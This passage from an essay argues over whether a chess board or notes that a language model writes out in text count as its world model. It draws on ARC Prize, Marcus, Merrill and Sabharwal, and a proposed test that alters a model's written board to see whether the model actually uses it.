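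ARC Prize calls the notes "compact symbolic world models", and they resemble the explicit record of entities that Marcus says language models lack. But Marcus's definition requires the record to be internal, and these notes are text.

### Whether a written board belongs to the model

One answer is that the text is part of the model's own working state, because the model chooses what to write and its later passes depend on it. Merrill and Sabharwal describe each intermediate token as "a kind of recurrent state". The vector that a recurrent network carries from one move to the next is normally considered part of the network, and a written board carries the position forward in the same way. On this view, it is arbitrary to count a position stored in activations but not the same position stored in tokens, especially since deployed models routinely write out intermediate steps.

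The opposing answer is that the text is an aid, like pencil and paper. Someone who can follow a game only by drawing the board after each move can't play blindfold chess, however accurate the drawings are. A FEN string also has the same effect on the next pass whether the model or the user wrote it, and everyone agrees that one from the user is an aid. ARC Prize takes a similar view of tests in which GPT-6 Astra could write and run programs. GPT-6 Astra built models of the games in code, including a tool that checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because its human test-takers had no scratch pad.

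Whether a written board can count as a world model depends on which of the three meanings is used. A coherent world model depends only on behaviour, so the state can be stored anywhere, as long as the claim is about the whole system of network and text. A causal state representation has to be in the activations, so a written board can't be one, though the network may form one when it reads the text. An explicit world model needs a stable record that the system can update, and a written board fits that description well unless "internal" rules out anything outside the network.

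A model may not use the reasoning it writes, and experiments can settle whether it does. Boman proposes replacing a model's written reasoning with a correct version, a slightly corrupted one, or irrelevant text of the same length, and comparing the answers. In chess, a researcher could move one bishop on the board that the model has written, leave the game record alone, and check whether the model's next move fits the altered board or the game record. This would be the textual equivalent of Karvonen's erased pawn. Boman reports no results, but the test is worth running because ChatGPT spelled out all four e's in "seventeen" and still answered three.

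Paper can store a position but can't update it, so the network has to work out what each move does before it writes the next position. With UCI notation, this takes little knowledge of chess because the record gives the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches. With PGN, a model that reads "Bb5" is given only the destination and has to know which bishop can reach it. If the model keeps a correct board this way through an unfamiliar game, its knowledge of how the pieces move must come from the network, though critics can still say that it doesn't hold the position internally.
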